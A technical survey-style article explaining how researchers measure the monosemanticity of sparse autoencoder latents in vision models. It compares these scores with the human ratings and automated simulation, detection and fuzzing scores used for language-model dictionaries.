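# Measuring the monosemanticity of vision dictionary features, and how it compares with language-model dictionaries

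## What is being scored: image encoders, sparse dictionaries and the idea of one concept per latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger model as a sum of a few parts chosen from a large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, use SAEs because the larger model's own units are often hard to interpret individually. They hope that each unit of the SAE, called a *latent*, is *monosemantic*, meaning that it stands for one concept, such as parrots or stripes. SAEs became popular for language models before spreading to image models. An SAE for an image model can easily have tens of thousands of latents, too many to check by eye, so researchers have developed monosemanticity scores, which differ quite a bit from one another.

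### Image encoders and their tokens

An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other parts of a system can use. Most encoders in this literature are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches, and treats each patch the way a language model treats a word. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches yields 196 of them. Every layer has one vector per patch (a patch token) and one extra vector (the class token, or CLS token), which starts out the same for every image and ends up summarizing the whole picture. In the Base size, each vector has 768 numbers. The tokens exchange information across the whole image at every layer, so a patch token from deep in the network can contain information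 about much more than its own square.

Two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, appear often in this work. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are trained together so that the vectors of an image and its own text point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs are pushed apart. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, used no text. They trained a student network to match the outputs of a teacher network whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The outputs were compared on the CLS tokens of different crops of the same image, and on patches that were masked in the student's input.

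### Polysemantic neurons

Here, a neuron is a unit of the original model. A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite this neuron contain whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which is evidence against the neuron detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share.

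The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can store more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them are active at once. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. If this explanation is right, researchers should look for features in directions in activation space rather than in single neurons.

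### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to find such directions in a one-layer language model. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, carried essentially the same equations over to the patch tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. For an activation vector x with d numbers, the encoder computes the activations of m latents,

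$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here f_i(x) is how strongly latent i fires, and d_i is the direction that it writes back into activation space. The directions together make up the *dictionary*. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)| .$$

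The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes activity, and λ sets their relative weight. Neither term measures whether a latent represents a single concept, so any monosemanticity an SAE has is a by-product of minimizing this loss.

Later variants mostly change how sparsity is enforced. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations on each input. A BatchTopK SAE, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one while the average number per input stays the same. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the input on its own, from the first few latents up to the full set.

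A made-up example fixes the vocabulary. Take an encoder with d = 768 and an SAE with 6,144 latents. The *width* is 6,144 and the *expansion factor* is 6,144/768 = 8. Run 10,000 vectors through the SAE and suppose that 200,000 activations in total come out above zero. Then *L0*, the average number of active latents per vector, is 20. Suppose also that 1,144 latents fire on none of the 10,000 vectors. They are *dead*, at least on this data, and 5,000 remain to score. For reconstruction, the usual measure is explained variance, which *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) writes as

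$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

with x̄ the mean vector. If the squared errors add up to 15,000 and the squared distances from the mean to 50,000, then R² is 0.7.

Lowering L0 also lowers R². In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer of CLIP and got an R² of 31.3% with K = 1, 66.8% with K = 20 and 74.9% with K = 50. At K = 20, the setting they chose, the dictionary fails to reconstruct about a third of the variation in CLIP's activations, and no score of the latents measures that missing part.

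The choice of input vectors to the SAE also matters. Pach and colleagues scored SAEs they had trained mainly on CLS tokens, where each image gives one activation per latent. An SAE on patch tokens gives one activation per latent for each patch, so a rule is needed to decide when the whole image activates a latent. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) take the maximum over patches when they need an image-level value, so one strongly activating patch is enough to give the whole image a high value.

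### What "one concept" means

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, state that the field has no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity. *Zoom In* offers a decent starting vocabulary, in which a pure feature responds to a single underlying variable and a polysemantic one to several unrelated variables. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, add two settings that a careful definition needs, a set of concepts at a stated granularity and an activation threshold above which a latent counts as on. A latent is then monosemantic, at a given granularity and threshold, if the inputs that push it over the threshold share one concept and activate it because of that concept.

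A monosemantic parrot latent should fire only on parrots, but it does not have to fire on every parrot. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list *feature absorption* among the known failures of SAEs, in which a general latent fails to fire in cases that a more specialised latent has taken over. A parrot latent that misses macaws for this reason is less useful, but it is still monosemantic. Duplicate latents and missing concepts are likewise faults of the dictionary as a whole, and an individual latent can be monosemantic in a dictionary that has plenty of both.

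People often let one of four other properties stand in for monosemanticity. All four can come apart from it.

Sparsity is the most common stand-in for monosemanticity. If the activations are arranged in a grid with a row for each input and a column for each latent, L0 counts the non-zero entries in a row, while monosemanticity concerns what the non-zero entries in a column have in common. A low L0 therefore doesn't guarantee monosemantic latents. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy model that has a single on/off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is right on A and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.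 If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. As Bricken and colleagues note, this exact argument doesn't apply to SAEs, which train on squared error, but it does show that extreme sparsity and polysemanticity can coexist. Chiaburu and colleagues make the general point for vision that a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular directions and few active latents are at most necessary for human-understandable concepts, not sufficient.

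A latent's top-activating images can look very different and still arguably share one concept. Stevens and colleagues found a latent in a CLIP dictionary that fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another fires on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. They found no comparable country latents in DINOv2, which makes sense because it was trained without captions.

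How easily a latent can be named depends on the person naming it as well as on the latent. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to a coarse pattern on one side of their field of view and a fine pattern on the other, probably as a cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. These neurons confused Olah and colleagues at first, but they later found them simple. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and see a simple concept in a latent that doesn't represent it. When Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2's dictionary for a counterpart to the Brazil latent, they found one that fired on their Brazilian pictures but responded most strongly to lamps in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Anyone who had seen only the Brazilian pictures would have named it "Brazil".

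Bricken and colleagues list "when does it fire" and "what does it do downstream" as two different things to interpret about a latent, and monosemanticity as defined above concerns only the first. To test the second, Stevens and colleagues encode an activation vector, change the value of one latent, decode, add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and compare the model's output before and after. Some latents detect things well but fail such tests. Pach and colleagues report that a fraction of theirs have no clear steering effect. Monosemanticity does depend on another causal question, which is what in the image makes the latent fire. A latent that fires on photographs of gulls may be responding to the sea behind them. Klotz and colleagues warn about this kind of confounding, and ruling it out here requires photographs of gulls away from the sea.

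### Five hard cases

The table applies the definition to five hypothetical latents, most of which resemble latents reported in the literature. It has no column for causal effect because activations alone cannot show the causal effect of any of the five.

| The latent fires on | One concept? | Rarely active? | Top images alike? | Easy to name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped things | Yes, if textures count as concepts | Probably not | In texture only | Yes |
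| one breed of dog | Yes | Yes, on varied data | Yes | Yes, for someone who knows dogs |
| two near-duplicate photographs | Undecidable | Extremely | Nearly identical | No |
| parrots or rulers | No | Possibly | Within each group | Yes, with an "or" |
| one thing strongly, a mixture weakly | Depends on the threshold | Less than the top images suggest | Yes | Yes, but the name fits only the strong end |

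A latent's score depends on how specific the list of concepts is. A latent for stripes fires on zebras, deckchairs and shirts, which have little else in common, so it seems to mix unrelated concepts if the list contains only objects. If the list is too specific, a latent can also score badly just for being general, which is not a flaw. Klotz and colleagues give the example of the bird attribute "striped belly", which an SAE may split between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies, neither of which matches the attribute well by itself.

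The breed latent is safer to call monosemantic, because anything that is one concept at the level of breeds is also one concept at the level of dogs. A general dog latent is monosemantic at the level of animals but mixed at the level of breeds. A breed latent's causal effect can still be coarser than its activations. Pach and colleagues increased the activation of a golden retriever latent inside LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder, and found that this could produce any dog-related output. They tentatively suggest that the chatbot makes fine distinctions less well than the encoder does.

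If a latent activates on only two near-duplicate photographs, there is too little evidence to tell whether it meets the definition. The pictures share a subject, background, camera angle and lighting, and the activations don't show which of these the latent responds to. The latent may well have memorised a scene, yet it would still score highly on any test of whether its images look alike. Image collections from the web contain near-duplicates, and Oquab and colleagues had to filter them out of DINOv2's training data. An evaluation set needs the same filtering, or else a rule that a latent is scored only if it activates on a minimum number of distinct images.

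A latent that fires on parrots and rulers counts as polysemantic only because the definition doesn't accept "parrots or rulers" as a single concept. Without some such rule, every latent would be monosemantic, since one can always join the things it fires on with "or". But the rule can't exclude every combination. Olah and colleagues describe a dog-head detector that unites a left-facing case with a right-facing one, and nobody wants to call that polysemantic. The definition therefore depends mostly on which things count as "unrelated", and that is a human judgement. Polysemanticity can also be missed in practice. If parrots always excite the latent more than rulers do, the top sixteen images are all parrots and the latent looks monosemantic. The latent also mixes the two in its output, because it has a single direction d_i and so writes the same vector, up to scale, for a parrot and for a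 ruler.

The last latent's weak activations can be harmless if they are on less typical examples of the same concept. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, fire strongly on curves in the expected orientation and moderately on less perfect or slightly rotated ones. If the weak activations are on boats and food, the latent is mixed, and whether it counts as monosemantic depends on the activation threshold. Klotz and colleagues count any activation above zero, while Filus and Pokuciński count only those above the latent's average on the training data. The same latent could pass under one rule and fail under the other, and the difference between the two results would be large if weak activations far outnumber strong ones.

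Researchers estimate monosemanticity with four families of scores. Human raters look at a latent's top-activating images and judge whether they show one thing, or compare two latents and judge which has the more unified set. Similarity scores, such as the MonoSemanticity score (MS) of Pach and colleagues, compare images by their vectors in an encoder and average the similarities of pairs that activate the latent together. Model judges, which are language or multimodal models, write an explanation of the latent and then try to predict from it where the latent activates. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this procedure from language-model work. Annotated-concept scores, which Klotz and colleagues use, compare a latent's activations with labels that people have already given the images.

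## How language-model dictionaries are scored

Researchers borrowed two methods for scoring image latents, human rating and model judging, from work on language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an SAE latent has one activation for every token. A judge can therefore assess where in a passage a latent fires, as well as whether it fires. The scores below differ mostly in which of these two judgments they are based on.

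### Blind human ratings

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. They had one annotator, a co-author, score latents and neurons of their one-layer language model without knowing which were which. To catch polysemanticity that the highest-activating examples hide, they divided each unit's range of activation, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples evenly from them. The annotator scored each interval separately against an overall hypothesis about the unit. The rubric covered confidence in the explanation, how well the activations fit it, how well the unit's effect on the next word fits it, and how specific it is.

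The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. The median latent interval scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Strong activations fitted the hypotheses better than weak ones, so some of these latents may well be mixed at weak activations. The gap between latents and neurons is too wide to attribute to one person's taste, but scores from a single annotator can't show how closely a second would agree.

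*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a larger blinded study, comparing ordinary SAEs with a variant that computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Five raters judged how interpretable 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B were, and seven did the same for 192 latents from Gemma-7B. They saw the latents in random order and weren't told which SAE or layer each came from, except that latents from Gemma's attention layers came in a separate batch. Each rater judged latents from both kinds of SAE at the same places in the model, which allows a paired comparison. The counts imply that each latent was rated only once, so this study can't measure agreement between raters either.

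*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, cites the Gated SAE paper as an example of how difficult it is to find statistically significant differences between architectures with interpretability scoring. With a few hundred ratings, it seems easy to tell latents from neurons but hard to tell one decent SAE from another.

### Explaining a latent and simulating it

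Bills and colleagues replaced the human rater with model judges in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and scored neurons this way. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to SAE latents as follows:

1. They took 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the latent's activation on every token and rescaled it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
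2. They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 most strongly activating fragments, with the activations, and asked for an explanation.
3. They gave GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten fragments without activations, five of them strongly activating and five random, and had it predict a number for every token.
4. They computed the correlation between predicted and true activations. This is the simulation score.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the explanation is "words beginning with w", and the test consists of one top fragment, "the wind blew west again", and one random fragment, "he was five years old".

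| Token | the | wind | blew | west | again | he | was | five | years | old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a for the true activations and s for the predictions, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(s-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2 \sum (s-\bar s)^2}} = \frac{120}{\sqrt{128 \times 126.9}} \approx 0.94 .$$

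On the random fragment alone, r is −0.25. The explanation wrongly predicts activity on "was" and misses the weak activation on "five", but two large activations in the top fragment outweigh both errors in the combined score.

This mixture of top and random fragments, called *top-and-random* sampling, was the standard for simulation. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that a sparse latent is inactive on most random text, so the test mainly measures whether the judge can tell the latent's largest activations from zero. A latent that fires strongly on one thing and weakly on a mixture can pass easily. When Cunningham and colleagues rescored their latents on random fragments only, the scores fell considerably, although the latents still beat alternatives such as principal components. But scores from random fragments alone are too low, because ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and a sample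 that small will usually miss the strong activations of all but the most common latents.

For their own automated test, Bricken and colleagues took half of their 60 short examples from across the activation intervals and half at random, and used weights to correct for the oversampling. Claude, Anthropic's language model, predicted the activations of latents much better than those of neurons.

A latent can also get a high simulation score without being monosemantic. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five latents of one dictionary, with scores from −0.11 to 0.57. The top score went to an explanation that lists the number 5, with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns. The second-highest, 0.55, went to an explanation about the letter W. A judge can predict a mixed latent's activity quite well if the explanation lists the mixture, which is the "parrots or rulers" problem again.

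### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argued that an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier. SAE latents are off almost everywhere, so knowing when a latent is on accounts for most of the variation in its activity. They gave an explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. To compare explanation methods, they tested each explanation on 100 passages that activate the latent (ten from each tenth of its activation distribution) and 100 that don't.

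In *detection*, the judge reads the explanation and a batch of five passages, then says whether each passage activates the latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge says whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. Guessing is right about half the time in both. Scoring 100,000 latents with the open model Llama 3.1 70B would have cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

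The same explanation can score very differently depending on the method. The explanation "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised a marked "is" as a linking verb, but linking verbs appear in many kinds of passages, and the explanation didn't specify which of them activate the latent. The explanation of another latent, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because a simulator also has to predict which parts of the address activate the latent. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

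To compare the scores with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people grade how well 81 explanations matched 700 passages. The grades ran from 1, for an explanation unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that describes the activation of the tokens. The rank correlation with these grades was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 explanations, fuzzing's lead could be due to chance, or to the grading scale, since the top grade is about tokens, which is what fuzzing tests. More importantly, the graders were not asked whether each latent stood for one concept, so these correlations support the scores as measures of explanation quality and only indirectly as measures of monosemanticity.

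The score also depends on which examples the explainer is given. Explanations written only from top-activating examples tend to be too narrow. For one latent, an explanation based on top examples described the concept of a buffer and scored 0.74 on detection. With examples from the whole range of activations, the explanation also included colloquial words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the score rose to 0.93. But for a food latent, the top examples produced a clear explanation that scored 0.89, while the whole range produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. The median detection score was slightly higher with the wider sample, at 0.74 against 0.72.

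### SAEBench and current values

The current standard test is a form of detection. It is one of eight metrics in SAEBench, which Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls the de facto standard suite for evaluating SAEs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, explains each of 1,000 latents that aren't dead, using passages that activate the latent strongly and others sampled in proportion to their activation. A judge then uses the explanation to predict which of 14 unlabelled passages activate the latent. Ten of these passages are random, two are top examples, and two are sampled in proportion to their activation. The score is the judge's accuracy.

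With that mix, a judge that always answers "no" gets ten of the 14 answers right and scores 0.71, if all answers count equally. Chanin ran the test five times on a 65,000-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B and got a mean of 0.839, or just under 12 right answers out of 14. This is a respectable result, but much less impressive against a baseline of 0.71 than against one of 0.5.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, provide recent values for the older scores, with Google's Gemini Flash as the judge. They measure detection by AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a random activating passage above a random inactive one.

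| Score | Recent mean | Without understanding | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (correlation) | 0.567 to 0.705, depending on the corpus | 0 | Pythia-160M |
| Detection (AUC) | 0.655 to 0.688, depending on the corpus | 0.5 | Pythia-160M |
| SAEBench test (accuracy) | 0.839 | 0.71 if the judge always says "no" | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents |

Paulo and colleagues had reported a median simulation score of only 0.29 in 2024. The language model, the judge and the choice of passages all changed in between, so the difference doesn't show that dictionaries improved.

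van der Ben and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They rescored the same latents after changing one thing at a time: the corpus, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the explanations, or the wording of the explanation. For each change they computed the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. When they reworded the explanations for Pythia-160M, it was 0.86 for simulation and 0.82 for detection. When they drew new passages from the same corpus, it fell to about zero for simulation and 0.18 for detection. The ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. A low value could also arise if all the latents were about equally easy to explain, but then ranking them would be pointless anyway.

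A dictionary's mean score over many latents was much more reliable than the score of any one latent. Even mean scores are of limited use for comparing dictionaries from different papers. The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and SAE architecture accounted for less than 7%.

Fuzzing was the least reliable score in this study, with no intraclass correlation above 0.35. A score's correlation with any other measure generally can't be expected to exceed the square root of its reliability, which is at most 0.59 here. Yet Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing and human graders in 2024. Fuzzing was probably more reliable in their set-up, so the human agreement they found may not carry over to other set-ups.

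SAEBench's automated interpretability score is fairly repeatable when averaged over 1,000 latents. Chanin estimates that a difference of 0.016 between two dictionaries, each scored once, exceeds the noise from rerunning the test. Training adds more noise. Chanin trained four slightly different kinds of Matryoshka SAE three times each, and the scores didn't differ reliably between kinds. Chanin could check some of SAEBench's other metrics on synthetic data with known features, but not this one, because the test requires real language to explain.

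### How scores move with width and L0

Wider dictionaries generally get higher scores. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and averaged the results for L0 between 40 and 200. Automated interpretability scores generally rose with width in all seven architectures they tested, and rose further in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with up to a million latents. Paulo and colleagues found the same on Gemma 2 9B, where a dictionary of 131,000 latents had a median detection score of 0.74 and one of 16,000 had 0.70. Both had an L0 between 30 and 70 in nearly every layer, so sparsity probably doesn't explain the gap. The model's neurons, restricted to the 32 most active on each token, scored 0.59.

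In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found little change with width. Their dictionaries were far smaller, and they held the sparsity penalty fixed as width changed, so L0 could vary.

Part of the rise probably comes from latents becoming narrower, which Bricken and colleagues call *feature splitting*. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. A narrow latent is easier to describe in a sentence than a broad one, even if each stands for a single concept, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that fewer latents mix concepts.

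The tests may also score narrow latents too highly. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for the word "the" in machine-learning prose and others for neighbouring technical subjects. An explanation such as "technical writing" would separate any of them from random web text but would not tell them apart. Paulo and colleagues criticise random inactive passages in general for this reason, and suggest using passages that activate latents with similar directions in the dictionary instead. SAEBench chooses its ten inactive passages at random.

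Rare latents also complicate comparisons between dictionaries of different widths. In 10 million tokens of web text, about 30% of the latents in the 131,000-latent dictionary fired 200 times or fewer, against about 10% in the 16,000-latent one. Any test that requires a minimum number of activating passages therefore excludes more of the wider dictionary, and the score covers only the remaining latents. Van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples per latent, which excluded 51% of the latents they had sampled from Apertus-8B.

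Karvonen and colleagues report that a lower L0 often helps interpretability, while a higher L0 improves reconstruction and reduces feature absorption. They recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also advise anyone proposing a new SAE to train it and the baselines at the same several L0 values between 20 and 200, so that a difference in sparsity isn't mistaken for a better method. Wider SAEs had latents that were easier to explain, but absorption got worse with width in every architecture, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

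### What the methods take from text

Simulation and fuzzing both need tokens that can be singled out. A word is small enough to have its own activation and meaningful enough for a judge to say whether it fits an explanation. A CLS token represents the whole image, so fuzzing has no part of the image to mark, and a simulator could predict only one number per image. Patch tokens have positions, but a patch is an arbitrary square that may contain half an ear and some grass, and its activation may also depend on other parts of the image.

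Text is also easy to excerpt. Paulo and colleagues could fit 40 passages into one prompt because 32 tokens are usually enough to show why a latent fires, though they accepted that such short passages would fail for latents that depend on longer context. Cropping an image is riskier because the encoder computed its activations from the whole image and might respond differently to the crop.

A language model judging text takes the same kind of input as the model under study. An image judge has to be multimodal or work from captions, so a low score may reflect what the judge missed in the image. The judge's ability affects the score even when the input is text. On the same explanations, Llama 3.1 70B had a median detection score of 0.74 and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.70.

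Bricken and colleagues' rubric also relies on the model producing text. In a related automated test, they gave Claude the explanation of a latent and asked whether the latent makes a given token more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test has no direct counterpart for an image latent because an image encoder outputs vectors, not next-word predictions. Detection is easier to apply to images because it only needs whole inputs and a judge that can perceive them. Sampling across activation intervals doesn't depend on text.

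## Human ratings of image latents

Researchers have asked people three kinds of questions about the units of image models. People may judge which of two sets of images is more focused on one thing, which measures how alike the images look. They may pick which of two new images activates a unit more strongly, which measures how well they can predict the unit's activation. Or they may describe what a unit's images have in common, which measures whether they can name a concept for it. Such studies are rare for vision SAEs. Chiaburu and colleagues, who ran a survey to check their caption-based score, note that most evaluations cover only reconstruction error and the structure of the dictionary.

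### Choosing the more focused set

Pach and colleagues ran a user study to test their MonoSemanticity score (MS), which averages the similarity of image pairs, weighted by activation. The study covered neurons from CLIP's last layer, latents from two SAEs trained on that layer, and latents from an SAE for SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and texts. Each question showed two grids, each with the 16 ImageNet images that most activated one of these units. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, chose the grid whose images looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. In total, 71 workers answered 1,000 questions, and the majority of three answers decided each one.

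The majority of raters chose the unit with the higher MS in 82.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose steadily with the gap between the two scores, from 56.6% for gaps below 0.1 to 100% for gaps between 0.8 and 0.9. The group with the smallest gaps had about 126 pairs, so guessing could plausibly produce 56.6%. People's choices therefore support MS when the scores differ widely, but this study provides no good evidence that people can detect small differences.

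The overall figure also depends on the mix of pairs. Pach and colleagues balanced the pairs across score gaps, so 82.8% is the agreement expected if every gap from 0 to 0.9 were equally common. In a real dictionary, small gaps are much more common than large ones. For a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's last layer with an expansion factor of 4, MS has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so two latents picked at random typically differ by about 0.2. At gaps of that size, the workers agreed with MS roughly 70% of the time. For ranking the latents of a single dictionary, 70% is a more realistic estimate than 82.8%, and it is clearly better than chance.

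Majority voting also raises the agreement rate. If the three workers erred independently, each could agree with MS on only about 75% of pairs and their majority would still agree on about 83%.

A latent can win in this study without being monosemantic, because the workers had to pick one of the two grids and the winner may only be the less mixed of two mixed units. The question was also mostly about whether the images look alike. A latent that fires on near-duplicate photographs would win almost every comparison, while the Brazil latent, with images ranging from a flag to the pavement of a beach, would probably lose many. The workers didn't have to name a concept or predict which other images would activate the unit.

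The workers also saw only the top 16 images, which may not include other things that a latent activates on more weakly. MS counts these weaker activations too, though with less weight, so the study couldn't test that part of the score.

### Predicting which image activates a unit

An older design, developed for neurons and not for SAE latents, tests prediction. Borowski and colleagues introduced it in *Exemplary natural images explain CNN activations better than state-of-the-art feature visualization* (2021), and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended it to nine image models. It works as follows:

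1. A participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly (positive references) and nine that activate it least (negative references).
2. Two new images appear between them, one of which activates the unit strongly and the other weakly.
3. The participant picks the image that they think activates the unit more, and says how confident they are.

A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues chose 84 units at random from each model and had 30 people judge each unit. They recruited the participants on Mechanical Turk, required them to complete practice trials, and included a few obvious questions to catch inattentive people. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed every quality check.

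With real photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time. The result hardly varied between models, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest and some had trained on hundreds of times more images than others. In every model, synthetic images optimised to excite the unit helped people less than photographs did.

That 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images are the most and least activating ones in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme images. Accuracy fell sharply even when the new images came from around the 99th percentile of activation, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the first version weren't reliably easy in the harder ones. These units were neurons, which respond to far more images than sparse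 latents do, so the drop might be smaller for latents. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that a clean set of top images describes the rest of a unit's activity.

The harder versions would need some changes to work for SAEs, because a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of images has zero activation at the 99th percentile. The new images would have to come from different activation levels among the images that activate the latent, much as Bricken and colleagues sampled text.

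A high score on this task doesn't require monosemanticity either. Suppose a unit responds to parrots and rulers, and its nine positive references include some of each. Someone who sees a new photograph of a ruler can match it to the rulers in the references and answer correctly. The simulation score for language models has the same weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between how many images a unit is active on and how easy it is for people to predict.

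Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, automated the task. They replaced the participant with LPIPS, which measures how similar two images look using the internal features of an image classifier. Their program finds the most similar positive reference for each of the two new images, then picks the new image with the closer match. They compared its choices with those of Zimmermann's participants on units from ResNet-50, an image classifier. The AUC reached 0.71 in early layers, where guessing would give 0.5, and agreement was weaker in later layers.

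The automated task was often too easy to separate good units from better ones, so Klindt and colleagues mainly used a simpler index, the average similarity of a unit's top five images. They applied it to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes. They compared the layer's neurons with directions from several methods, including a small SAE and K-means, which clusters activation vectors and uses each cluster's centre as a direction. The index has an arbitrary scale, and scores closer to zero are better. The SAE's directions scored higher than the neurons, but K-means scored higher still, with a mean of −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best SAE.

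This was useful early evidence that an SAE isn't automatically the best way to find interpretable directions, but it is weak evidence about current vision SAEs. It covers one early layer of one small-scale model, and no human rated the K-means or SAE directions. The index may also favour clustering, because K-means groups images with similar activations, so a cluster's top images are likely to look alike whether or not the cluster corresponds to a concept. Klindt and colleagues found that clusters beat neurons even in untrained networks, which have learned no concepts.

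Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) later improved the automation. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they introduced a score that needs no human evaluation and correlates well with existing human measurements. They also checked the score's predictions in a new experiment with people. The workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, also reports this experiment.

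### Saying what the images share

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked people directly whether they could see and name a concept in SAE latents from every layer of a vision transformer. The researchers rated 640 units per layer, a random mix of latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. They answered "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) to whether each unit was interpretable, and briefly explained each rating. Because the researchers might have been too good at finding patterns, 16 people from outside the field also rated units. Both groups rated latents significantly higher than neurons in every layer.

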